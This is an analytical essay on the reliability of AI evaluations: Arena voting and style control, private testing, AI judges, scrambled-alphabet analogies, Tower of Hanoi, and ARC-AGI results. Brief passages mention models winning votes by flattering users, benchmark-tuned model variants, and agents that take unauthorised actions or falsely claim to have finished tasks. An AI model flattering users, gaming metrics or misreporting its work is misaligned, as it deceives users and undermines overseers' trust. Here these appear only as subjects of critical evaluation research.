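On a subset of hard prompts, GPT-4o-mini fell from 4th to 11th and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to share first place. LMSYS changed its method after seeing a result it found odd, which can be a way of changing the standard to get a preferred result. But its reason for the change did not depend on which models would benefit, and it applied the control to all of them and published both rankings along with the code.

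The control can remove too much or too little. If a model explains its reasoning step by step, its answer may be both longer and more often correct, and the regression may attribute votes for correctness to length. LMSYS acknowledged this problem and said it wanted to run randomised trials, which could vary the style of answers while holding their content fixed. The four features also leave out much of what people mean by style. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues observed that newer models seemed more emotionally expressive than older ones, and added emojis and sentiment to the controls. These additions can also remove too much, since a positive tone may go along with better answers.

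Style control is now the default for the main text ranking, though Arena also publishes the uncontrolled version. The control still makes a large difference. One OpenAI model was 23rd in Arena's default table in late 2026 and 43rd in the uncontrolled one. The two tables date from slightly different times, but a few more votes are unlikely to explain a 20-place gap. The model ranked higher with the control, so its style apparently lost it votes. In August 2025 the operators switched the control off for the ranking of models that search the web, because style affected those votes differently and they wanted to study how.

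### What anonymous voting removes

Hiding the names prevents labelling effects like the one Kleinert and colleagues found. Some users try to get round this by asking a model its name. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes a filter from July 2025 that removes such conversations, which make up less than 4% of votes. A regular user may still recognise a model by its style, which a filter for revealing prompts will not catch.

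An experiment in 2026 showed that votes can be biased even when the models' names are hidden. From March, Arena turned 10% of its ordinary chats into votes by showing two anonymous answers to users who had been talking to a model they had chosen. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports two biases in these votes. Users favoured the answer on the left, and models did better if they came from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. Users may have liked that company's style, since they had chosen one of its models. A model may also continue a conversation more smoothly when a related model wrote the first part. Arena corrected for both biases as it does for length, by adding a term for each to the regression.

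Hiding the models' names doesn't prevent users from being swayed by how an answer is written. A user who asks why a program crashes can try the suggested fix before voting, but one who asks about the causes of a medieval war usually has to judge by how convincing the answer sounds. A fluent, confident answer that is wrong may then beat a hesitant one that is correct. A model can also win votes by praising the user's ideas.

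### Llama 4 and the dispute over private testing

In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that differed from the one it released to the public. LMArena said this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). It published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, arranged to test the public version as well, and changed its rules.

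The customised version still ranked higher than the public one months later. In LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, a ranking without style control based on votes released that July, the customised version was ninth, just ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the public version was not in the top ten. Users really did prefer the customised version's answers, but their votes were not evidence about the model that people could download.

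Three weeks after the Llama 4 episode, researchers from Cohere, Princeton, Stanford and other institutions published a broader criticism, *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They objected that large companies could privately test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private versions that Meta had tested before releasing Llama 4. Willison (2025) noted in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that scores on the site were by then influencing billions of dollars of investment.

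Choosing the best of many results inflates the score even when the versions are equally good. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions and each gets 1,000 votes, the minimum Arena requires. Ratings based on so few votes have a standard error of roughly 10 points. On average, the highest-scoring version will land about 15 points above its true rating. In Arena's default table for late 2026, 15 points separated 5th place from 19th.

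New votes fix this because the luck does not carry over to them. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, treats a score from private testing as preliminary until the model has received enough new votes after its release. The site introduced the "preliminary" tag in September 2025, some months after the dispute. A company that wants its score listed just before a public release must also confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical, which addresses the problem with Llama 4.

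But the private versions may also differ in how much voters like them. Picking the most popular one then tunes the model to the site's users, and fresh votes from the same users will confirm the choice. Arena also gives each company conversations from its private tests to help it improve its models. A company that runs many tests can therefore learn a lot about what voters ask and like, which may help it prepare a model for the rankings.

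The operators defend private testing by arguing that companies try out many versions privately anyway, and that testing on the site gives the public a say in which one goes forward. Any company may test several versions, and LMArena counted more than 300 pre-release tests by April 2025. This answers the charge that the rules favour particular companies, but it is a weaker answer to the complaint about the results, because a company with the money to build 27 versions benefits far more from the same rule than a small laboratory with one.

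Both sides had something at stake. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a press article about the paper, pointed out that Cohere makes its own models and that they did not rank very highly on the site. Arena sells evaluations to the companies it ranks, and Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, put its annualised revenue from this service at $100 million. These interests don't affect the argument about luck, which anyone can check with a calculation.

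### Whether votes track correctness

In *Style Over Substance* (2025), Wu and Aji showed crowd workers, experts and language models machine-written answers with deliberate flaws to test whether these judges noticed errors. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. This shows that judges can penalize a visible fault more than a serious one. Controlling for length would not solve this, because two answers of equal length can differ in accuracy. The study can't show how often false answers win on Chatbot Arena, where people write their own prompts and may know more about the subject than a hired crowd worker does.

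Votes can be compared with correctness only on questions whose answers someone can check, and many prompts on the site have no such answers. Arena has added rankings that depend less on users' preferences. Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, follows models as they carry out tasks and records, for example, whether users download the resulting files or ask for another attempt. An index from October 2026 tracks failures such as actions the user did not authorise and false claims to have finished a task.

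Measures like these can also reward the wrong thing. Until September 2026, Agent Arena scored "steerability" by whether a model fixed a mistake right after the user corrected it. A model that got everything right the first time therefore earned no credit, while one that made many mistakes had many chances to succeed. The score now counts every turn that Arena can judge. The old measure had poor construct validity, even though it was based on observed behaviour rather than votes.

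### AI judges

Developers often use language models as judges instead of human voters because the models are faster and cheaper. These AI judges share some human biases, and there is a separate control for each one.

| The judge may favour | Control |
|---|---|
| The answer in a particular position | Show each pair in both orders, and count a win only if the verdict stays the same |
| The longer answer | Add the difference in length to the regression, as in style control |
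| Its own writing, or that of related models | Use judges from other companies, and compare their verdicts with human ones or with known answers |

The last bias is plausible because, in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5 could identify its own answers far better than people could. But a judge can pass all three controls and still prefer worse answers. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) found that AI judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

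Since July 2026, Arena has also ranked models without new votes, according to its *Product Changelog*. It uses reward models, which are programs built from millions of past votes to score answers. A program that learns to predict votes will probably learn the voters' weaknesses too. If past voters preferred confident mistakes, the program may score such mistakes highly.

### Whether style should count

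Style is part of what users value, so one can argue that the ranking needs no correction for it. When LMSYS introduced its control for style, it acknowledged that human preference depends on how a model says something as well as on what it says. For someone following twelve steps to repair a boiler, a numbered list is a real improvement over a dense paragraph. A person choosing a chatbot for everyday use might reasonably prefer the uncontrolled ranking, because it reflects the answers as users see them.

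This is a good defence of the votes as a measure of preference. It works less well when a higher rating is taken as evidence that a model can do more, since a developer could raise the rating by making the answers longer. It also treats all preferences alike, although users would drop some of them if they learned more. Someone who finds an error in the repair instructions will still like the numbered list, but will no longer be glad that the model sounded confident. Users vote before finding out, and the site records the same vote whether they liked the list or the confidence.

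## Altered analogies and the Tower of Hanoi: overestimating and underestimating reasoning

Reasoning puzzles avoid a weakness of Chatbot Arena, because researchers can mark the answers right or wrong instead of asking users which one they prefer. But a model may answer correctly because it worked out the rule or because it saw many similar puzzles in training. Researchers can test for this by altering the puzzles in ways that should not matter to anyone who understands them, which is the third of Mitchell's six principles. A model that relied on familiarity should do worse on the altered puzzles. The alteration could also make the puzzles harder for an unrelated reason, in which case a test meant to correct an overestimate would produce an underestimate. Researchers have argued about this twice, over analogies and over puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi.

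### Analogies in a scrambled alphabet

If abcd changes to abce, what does ijkl change to? Most people answer ijkm, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. Hofstadter proposed puzzles like this in the 1980s to study analogy in a simple setting. A more literal solver could replace the last letter with e and answer ijke, so the "correct" answer is the one that follows the more abstract rule.

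In 2023, the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave letter-string puzzles to GPT-3 and to 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. GPT-3 beat the average student on most types of puzzle. It also did well on number grids, word analogies and stories, and the psychologists concluded that it had an emergent ability to reason by analogy.

GPT-3 had seen the ordinary alphabet countless times, so Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, tested it on puzzles that were less likely to resemble its training data. Some used a scrambled alphabet, which solvers could see in full:

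xylkwbfztnjrqahvgmuopdicse

In this alphabet, if qahv changes to qahm, what does kwbf change to? Only the last letter changes, from v (the 16th letter) to m (the 18th), so the rule is to move the last letter forward two places. The letter f is seventh and t is ninth, so the answer is kwbt. A solver who used the ordinary alphabet would see a move of nine letters back from v to m, but could not make the same move from f, which has only five letters before it.

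GPT-3 did worse on such puzzles. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, then ran a larger test with GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and 263 people. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet out of order, and in some puzzles they replaced the alphabet with a list of symbols. On the simplest puzzles, averaged over all the alphabets including the ordinary one, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People did about equally well on all the alphabets, while the models did worse on the less familiar ones, especially those made of symbols.

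The pattern was weaker when the puzzles themselves were harder, for example when the letters to be changed ran in reverse or had x's between them. With three such complications, people got only 26% right and GPT-4 20%, and scrambling the alphabet made little difference. The models' scores were already so low that they had little room to fall, so this doesn't show that they coped well with scrambling.

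Lewis and Mitchell also altered the number grids, in which a solver has to complete three rows such as 2 3 4, 3 4 5 and 4 5 ? (here, with 6). The 2023 study had always put the blank in the bottom right corner.

| Correct answers | Original grids | Blank in a random position | Symbols instead of digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72% | 77% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81% | 48% | 79% |
| GPT-4 | 81% | 48% | 79% |

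Both models did better than people on the original grids but much worse than people once the blank moved. GPT-4 could find the blank when asked where it was, so it had not simply misread the format. A blank at the end may be easier for a language model because it only has to continue the text. The symbols hardly affected either model, so they did not depend on every familiar feature of the grids.

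### Whether the scrambled alphabet tests counting

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the scrambled alphabet tests more than analogy. To see that m comes two places after v, a solver has to find their positions in an unfamiliar list, which requires precise counting, and language models were known to be bad at that. A model could therefore identify the analogy correctly and still get the letter wrong.

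They tested this by giving GPT-4 the ability to write and run code. Nobody told it to use code for these puzzles, but it typically wrote a few lines to look up the positions of the letters and then explained the rule. With code, GPT-4 did about as well as the 196 people who attempted the same kinds of puzzle. Its accuracy, calculated from the error counts, was 67% when the rule involved steps of one place and 50% when it involved steps of two. Without code, it did significantly worse than people.

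One of GPT-4's failures supports the counting explanation particularly well. It got nine of ten puzzles wrong when it had to extend a sequence by a step of two. In those nine, it assumed the step was one and didn't use code to measure it. In the tenth, it used code and answered correctly. Webb and colleagues also tried a second scrambled alphabet, which GPT-4 could not have seen, and the results were nearly identical.

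But the comparison changed how much GPT-4 could reason as well as its ability to count. GPT-4 could reason at length before answering when it had code, but the researchers told it to give only the answer when it didn't. Some of the improvement may have come from the extra reasoning. A fairer control would have let GPT-4 write out its reasoning in both conditions and varied only whether it had code.

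Counting also can't easily explain the drop on the number grids, since moving the blank requires no extra counting. The same is true of the story analogies, in which a solver chooses which of two stories is more like a third. In the 2023 data, GPT-4 chose correctly for 16 of 18 stories when the right answer came first, but for only 11 when it came second. Lewis and Mitchell confirmed that the order affected GPT-4 but not people. They published these results after the reply about counting, so it did not address them. The experiments suggest that Webb and colleagues were right about a large part of the drop on letter strings, but that the original claim about analogy in general was too strong.

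### How extra demands hide an ability

Psychologists call a requirement like counting an auxiliary task demand, meaning something a test requires beyond the ability it is supposed to measure. In Hu and Frank's grammar tests, the extra demand was answering a question about the sentences, which hid the competence that some models showed in the probabilities they assigned to the sentences. Hu and Frank were particularly concerned with smaller models, which may have more trouble with the extra step.

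Suppose a model finds the right rule in 90% of letter-string puzzles, whether the alphabet is ordinary or scrambled. It looks up letters correctly 99% of the time in the ordinary alphabet but only 60% of the time in the scrambled one. If the two kinds of error are independent, it scores 0.90 × 0.99, or 89%, on the ordinary puzzles and 0.90 × 0.60, or 54%, on the altered ones. Its score falls by 35 points even though its grasp of analogy is the same.

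A drop on altered puzzles is therefore good evidence that the original score does not generalise to those puzzles, but weaker evidence about why. The model may have memorised similar items, learned a rule that works only in familiar cases, or have the ability but fail at an extra demand. Separating these explanations requires further tests, such as asking only for the next letter or supplying a counting tool.

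People have to take the altered version too, because the alteration might have made the puzzle harder or less clear for everyone. Hodel and West used their human results to check that the new puzzles were valid, not to decide whether GPT-3 could reason. Mitchell's essay *Jagged Intelligence*, in The Yale Review, gives an example where human results are clearly needed. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are rather small. The total is 190 whatever their size. Researchers at Apple found that irrelevant details of this kind made all the models they tested do substantially worse. Some schoolchildren would probably subtract the five too, and we would need to know how many before concluding that the error isn't a human one.

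If people do equally well on both the original and altered versions, that shows only that the alteration is easy for people. It may still be hard for a model for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested, as counting was for GPT-4.

### Children and an alphabet of symbols

In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2026) tried to keep the extra demands small by using puzzles that children could solve. They tested 62 adults, about 40 children aged seven to nine, and four models from 2024. All of them attempted five short puzzles in each of three alphabets, which were the ordinary Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and an invented one that began \* @ % ! ^ #. In the invented alphabet, if \* @ changes to \* %, then ! ^ should change to ! #.

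| Correct answers | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

The children are a better comparison than the adults. GPT-4o did much better than they did with the Latin alphabet, so a test using only ordinary letters would have suggested that it was better at analogy. With symbols, it was 19 points worse. The children's scores did not fall, although they had never seen the symbols used as an alphabet.

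Stevenson and colleagues also tested the extra demand separately, by asking the models which symbol came one or two places before or after another. Claude 3.5 did this well in all three alphabets, so an inability to find the next symbol does not explain why its analogy score fell from 68% to 46%. It might explain Llama's drop, because Llama had trouble with the symbols on both tasks. All the models were worse at finding a symbol two places away than the one next to it, which gives some support to the counting explanation.

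The researchers limited each answer to ten tokens, which left no room for written reasoning. They wanted conditions close to those of the children, who did not write out their reasoning either. But a child can think silently before answering, while these models do much of their step-by-step work in the text they produce, so the limit may have handicapped the models more. The results show that models from 2024 did not transfer the rule to symbols when they had to answer at once. This finding is narrower than the question in the paper's title.

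### How models did in 2026

By November 2026, one model could solve almost all of the scrambled-alphabet puzzles. *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026) tested five newer models on 1,200 puzzles each, taken from the set that Webb and colleagues had used. The last row of the table shows the 2024 result for GPT-4 with code, which comes from only 120 puzzles.

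| Correct answers | Steps of one | Steps of two |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |
| GPT-4 with code (2024) | 67% | 50% |

People had averaged 51.5% on the puzzles with steps of two, and four of the five models scored well above that. Long and colleagues do not mention giving the models a tool for running code. If the models had no such tool, GPT-5.4 did the counting itself, and the specific difficulty with counting that Webb and colleagues described had nearly disappeared. Either way, the claim that language models cannot solve these altered analogies is out of date.

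The puzzles had been public since 2023, however, and all five models came out later. An altered puzzle loses much of its value as a control once it has been online long enough to appear in training data. The scores give some evidence against pure memorisation. GPT-5.4 scored 89.3% on the easier set at low reasoning effort and 99.2% at high effort, and more reasoning should not help much if a model is recalling stored answers. The large differences between models also suggest that the puzzles' being online was not enough for a model to solve them. A new alphabet would be a better test, and Webb and colleagues had already shown that one is easy to make, but Long and colleagues used only the old one.

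Some of the lowest scores may understate the models' reasoning. At steps of two, Qwen got 3% right and GLM 7% on puzzles that required repairing a broken sequence. In 2024, GPT-4 with code got all ten of its puzzles of this type wrong, but every answer followed a valid alternative rule. In a sorting puzzle, for example, changing adcbe to abcde could mean sorting the letters or swapping the second and fourth. For mjkli, sorting gives ijklm and swapping gives mlkji. Long and colleagues accepted only the intended answer and did not classify the errors, so we can't tell how many of the wrong answers were reasonable.

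### Why the Tower of Hanoi takes so many moves

The second dispute began in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). It concerned reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out a long chain of working before they answer. The researchers suspected that ordinary mathematics benchmarks had leaked into training data, so they used puzzles they could enlarge step by step without changing the rules.

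In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks sits on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without placing a disk on a smaller one. The largest disk can move only when its peg holds nothing else and another peg is empty, so all the other disks have to be on the remaining peg. This splits the solution into three stages.

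1. Move the n − 1 smaller disks to the spare peg.
2. Move the largest disk to its destination, which takes one move.
3. Move the n − 1 smaller disks on top of it.

If M(n) is the smallest number of moves for n disks, then

$$M(n) = 2M(n-1) + 1, \qquad M(1) = 1.$$

Adding 1 to both sides gives $M(n) + 1 = 2\,[M(n-1) + 1]$, so $M(n) + 1$ doubles with every extra disk. It starts at 2 for a single disk, so it equals $2^n$, and $M(n) = 2^n - 1$. Three disks take seven moves: three to clear the two smaller disks, one to move the largest, and three to put the smaller disks back on top of it.

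Apple's researchers asked the models to list every move, and a program checked the list. One illegal move made the whole solution wrong. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size and could write up to 64,000 tokens. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when allowed to reason first, solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time. The reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and their accuracy fell to about zero on larger puzzles. As the puzzles approached this point, the models also started writing less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left.

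On easy puzzles, ordinary language models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both kinds failed on hard ones. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current methods might be running into "fundamental barriers" to general reasoning.

### Which criticisms hold

The best-known reply was Lawsen (2025), *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. Claude Opus wrote most of it, and Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes Lawsen as saying it was meant as obvious satire. It still contained serious points, some better than others.

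The strongest criticism concerned another of Apple's puzzles, in which actors and their agents have to cross a river. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. With a boat for three people, at most five pairs can get across, but Apple had tested the models with six or more. No solver could have succeeded, so those failures aren't evidence of weak reasoning. Apple dropped them from its revised paper, but pointed out that the models mostly failed even with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves.

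*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated the river crossing with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable versions. Gemini had little trouble with small puzzles with a two-person boat, including the kind on which the models Apple tested had failed. It also reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, but struggled with four or five pairs and a three-person boat.

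With a boat that holds four, one pair can take the others across one pair at a time, returning after each trip for the next. Nobody is separated from their own agent, and 100 pairs need 197 crossings that repeat this simple pattern. With a boat that holds three, the solver has to separate some of the pairs and plan ahead to keep everyone safe. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of how much reasoning the puzzle requires.

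Lawsen's objection about output limits is weaker. He estimated that a model needs about ten tokens to write one move of the Tower of Hanoi.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |

The 64,000-token limit made 13 disks impossible, and Apple removed all puzzles with more than 12. But the models were already failing at eight disks, where the full list of moves would have fit within the limit more than 20 times. Lawsen acknowledged that the collapse came well before the limit and suggested that the models chose to stop early. One model had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early may explain some incomplete answers, but not the illegal moves. Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks, the first mistake typically came after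 40 or 50 of the 255 moves.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested the objection by asking Gemini for only a few moves at a time. Each new request started where the last one ended, so no single answer was long. Gemini still began to fail at around eight disks. When two copies of the model worked on the puzzle together, they did worse, and often moved disks back and forth without getting closer to a solution.

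A more promising explanation is that longer solutions give a model more chances to make a mistake. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, it will complete 31 moves correctly 73% of the time, but 255 moves only 8% of the time and 1,023 moves almost never. Its score would collapse even though its accuracy on each move stayed the same. Apple's researchers replied to a related criticism by removing the randomness from one model's choice of words, and it still failed at about the same puzzle size. That rules out random word choice as the main cause, but a model can make occasional mistakes without any randomness. A constant error rate doesn't fit all the data, though, since Claude sometimes made its first mistake earlier with 12 disks than with 10.

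Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, instead of the 32,767 moves. Their accuracy was very high, although he ran only a few trials. This is good evidence that the models knew the method but had trouble carrying it out. Apple's researchers answered that programs for the Tower of Hanoi are common in training data, so writing one shows little about reasoning. This is a fair objection, but it also applies to their own test. If the models had already memorised the method, an inability to discover it can't explain why they failed to list the moves.

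This also affects Apple's finding, especially striking to many readers, that giving the models the algorithm did not improve their scores. If they already knew the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi, repeating it would not help. Apple's researchers therefore repeated the experiment with a less familiar puzzle about swapping checkers, and again found no benefit. But the algorithm they supplied for that puzzle was a search that tries possible moves and backtracks from dead ends. Following it by hand can take far more work than writing out a known solution, so supplying it did little to make the puzzle easier.

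Apple's puzzles did expose a real weakness in models from the first half of 2025, which could not reliably carry out a long procedure in text without tools. This matters to anyone who needs such work done, but it is not evidence of a fundamental barrier. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 completed day-long software tasks that also involve many dependent steps, though software work allows running the code and correcting mistakes along the way, which the puzzles did not.

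Apple's paper also included no test of people on the puzzles, though comparison with people had been very useful in the analogy dispute. Many people who understand the Tower of Hanoi would probably make a mistake if they had to write down 255 moves without seeing the disks. If they failed at about the same number of disks as the models, we would say they had lost track, and few of us would conclude that their thinking was an illusion.

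## ARC puzzles: right answers and the rules behind them

The AI researcher François Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019 to compare people and machines fairly. Its puzzles need no special knowledge, and for years people were much better at them. The best models now score close to 100%, but a high score doesn't show what rule a model used to get its answers.

### How a puzzle works

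An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, the same hidden rule has turned the first grid into the second, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In a simple example, the first grid of each pair contains several coloured shapes, and the rule is to remove the highest and lowest ones, whatever their size or colour. Grids can be up to 30 by 30 cells, each cell has one of ten colours, and an answer counts only if every cell is right.

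Every ARC puzzle has its own rule. Chollet wrote 1,000 puzzles and published 800. He kept the other 200 for private tests, so that a model could not have memorised their answers. But developers can still train a model on thousands of similar puzzles. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) lists several programs that generate such puzzles and adds a new one.

### The first two versions

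The 2024 ARC Prize offered $600,000 for a program that solved more than 85% of 100 private puzzles. The best entry scored about 54%. That December, a pre-release version of o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, scored 87.5% on another set of 100 unpublished puzzles. Mitchell's essay *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* puts the computing cost at close to $5,000 per puzzle, far above the competition's limits.

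Whether o3 had reached human level depends on which humans it is compared with. Two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the following year's competition. But in LeGris and colleagues' study of about 1,700 people, the average score on a somewhat easier public set was 64%.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the competition, announced a harder version of the test, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. Its designers had criticised the first version, now called ARC-AGI-1, in their report on the 2024 competition, about two weeks before the o3 result. They wrote that brute-force programs had together solved about half the private puzzles in 2020. They also thought competitors had received so many scores on the same 100 puzzles that information about the puzzles had leaked. These were good reasons for a new test whether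 or not o3 succeeded.

Between two and ten members of the public attempted each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, and the designers kept only puzzles that at least two people solved. People as a group can therefore solve 100% of the puzzles, but a typical person may not be able to. The winning competition entry in 2025 scored 24%. That December, the startup Poetiq reached 75% on the public puzzles using GPT-5.2, for under $8 per puzzle. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) called this well beyond human level, which makes sense only in comparison with an individual.

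A year later, Yi-Chia Chen won the first Grand Prize with 91.25% on the hidden puzzles, according to EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) also reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. The model is tiny by current standards, yet it beat the previous year's winning score. A moderate score on ARC-AGI-2 is therefore weak evidence of general intelligence.

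### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games whose rules and goal the player must discover by trying things. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* contrasts this with the first two versions, which tested passive reasoning because the solver received all the information at the start. The designers were already discussing a preview in August 2025, months before the 24% entry won on ARC-AGI-2, so they made this criticism before models had mastered the earlier test. By the end of 2025 they also worried that models had trained on ARC data, because models used the correct colour for each digit in ARC's text format without being told the code (ARC Prize, 2025).

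The score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on how many actions a player needs. About 500 members of the public tried the games, and the baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. A score of 100% means completing every level in no more actions than its baseline. ARC Prize's May 2026 analysis, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. The scores below, from ARC Prize's published results, show how quickly this changed.

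| Model, 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| GPT-6, September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Inkling 2 Small, November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, November | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| GPT-6.2, November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

The jump in scores from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 is partly due to a change in the test setup. The official July setup discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that this had held GPT-5.6 back, and that keeping the reasoning and summarising older material roughly tripled its scores. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it used the same setup for every company to keep the comparison fair.

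In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave results for both conditions. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup, where the model can carry forward notes, and 99.9% when it could also keep its hidden reasoning. If the standard setup was the same in July, the new model accounts for about 55 points of the jump and the setup for 37. People remember what they worked out a moment ago, so the second condition is closer to how they solve puzzles. The standard setup is still useful for comparing companies, and Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score there, 81.2%, according to Faisal.

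The designers wrongly predicted that machines would need many more actions than people even after machines could complete the games. Astra, when it kept its reasoning, needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize acknowledged this and called the result a step change in capabilities.

ARC Prize did not claim that Astra was AGI, because it had said at the launch that mastering the games would not prove that. It also pointed out that the games lack the complexity of the real world because they have fixed rules and closed-ended goals. It is now planning ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027, to test whether systems can invent new ideas. That would be a harder criterion, but it would not contradict what ARC Prize said at the launch.

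### Asking for the rule as well as the grid

All these scores depend only on results, such as the final grid or the number of actions. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Yi and colleagues also asked for the rule behind each answer. They used ConceptARC, a simpler collection that one of them, Melanie Mitchell, had introduced with two colleagues in *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), when people still did far better than machines. ConceptARC has 480 test items built around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below".

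Three models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, received each grid as rows of digits, with each digit standing for a colour. They had to return a rule in words and a finished grid. The human answers came from the 2023 study, in which people saw coloured pictures. The researchers sorted the rules by whether they captured the intended idea, fitted the demonstrations in an unintended way, or did not fit them at all.

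For the puzzle about removing the top and bottom objects, Claude and a human participant both gave the intended rule. Gemini's rule ranked the shapes by size, broke ties by the digits that stood for their colours, and removed the first two. It fit the demonstrations but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. o3's rule was to remove all the smallest objects, which did not fit even the demonstrations.

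| | o3 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct grids | 75.6% | 55.0% | 60.4% | 73% |
| *Rules given with correct grids:* | | | | |
| Intended | 72.7% | 80.3% | 72.4% | 74.0% |
| Unintended but fits | 20.9% | 9.5% | 19.7% | 3.2% |
| Does not fit | 6.3% | 9.1% | 7.9% | 4.1% |
| Missing or unclear | 0% | 1.1% | 0% | 18.8% |

The models could run Python code in these trials. o3 got slightly more grids right than people did, but it gave an unintended or incorrect rule for 27% of its correct grids, compared with 7% for people.

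In Mitchell's summary, the models gave the intended rule about 70% of the time and people about 90%. The human figure, 91%, leaves out the rules that nobody could classify. If all of those were unintended or wrong, it would fall to 74%, about level with o3 and Gemini. That assumption is extreme, and the wording of the rules also suggests a real difference, since people more often mentioned objects and shapes, while the models more often mentioned cells, rows and numbers.

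The difference in format may explain part of the gap. A person looking at a picture can't rank colours by their code numbers, because the picture doesn't show them. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might use similar shortcuts if they had to work from digits, but nobody has tested this. Their main point is that high scores on the digit version were not enough to establish humanlike abstraction, though people had taken them as evidence of it.

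### Right rules with wrong grids

When the models saw pictures, accuracy instead understated their ability to identify the intended rules. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) had already found that a version of GPT-4 that could see images did substantially worse on ConceptARC than the text-only version. In the newer study, o3 drew only 29.2% of the grids correctly from pictures, and only 5.6% without Python. But it stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the items. Gemini drew 5.8% of the grids correctly and stated the intended rule for 23.5% of the items, while Claude drew 6.9% correctly and stated the rule for 14.4%.

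The models often got the size of a grid wrong, put an object slightly out of place or confused colours. Such errors affected about half of o3's answers and over three quarters of Gemini's. The accuracy of o3's grids was 46 points lower with pictures than with text, but the rate at which it stated the intended rule was only about 17 points lower. Most of its trouble with pictures was therefore in reading and drawing the grids.

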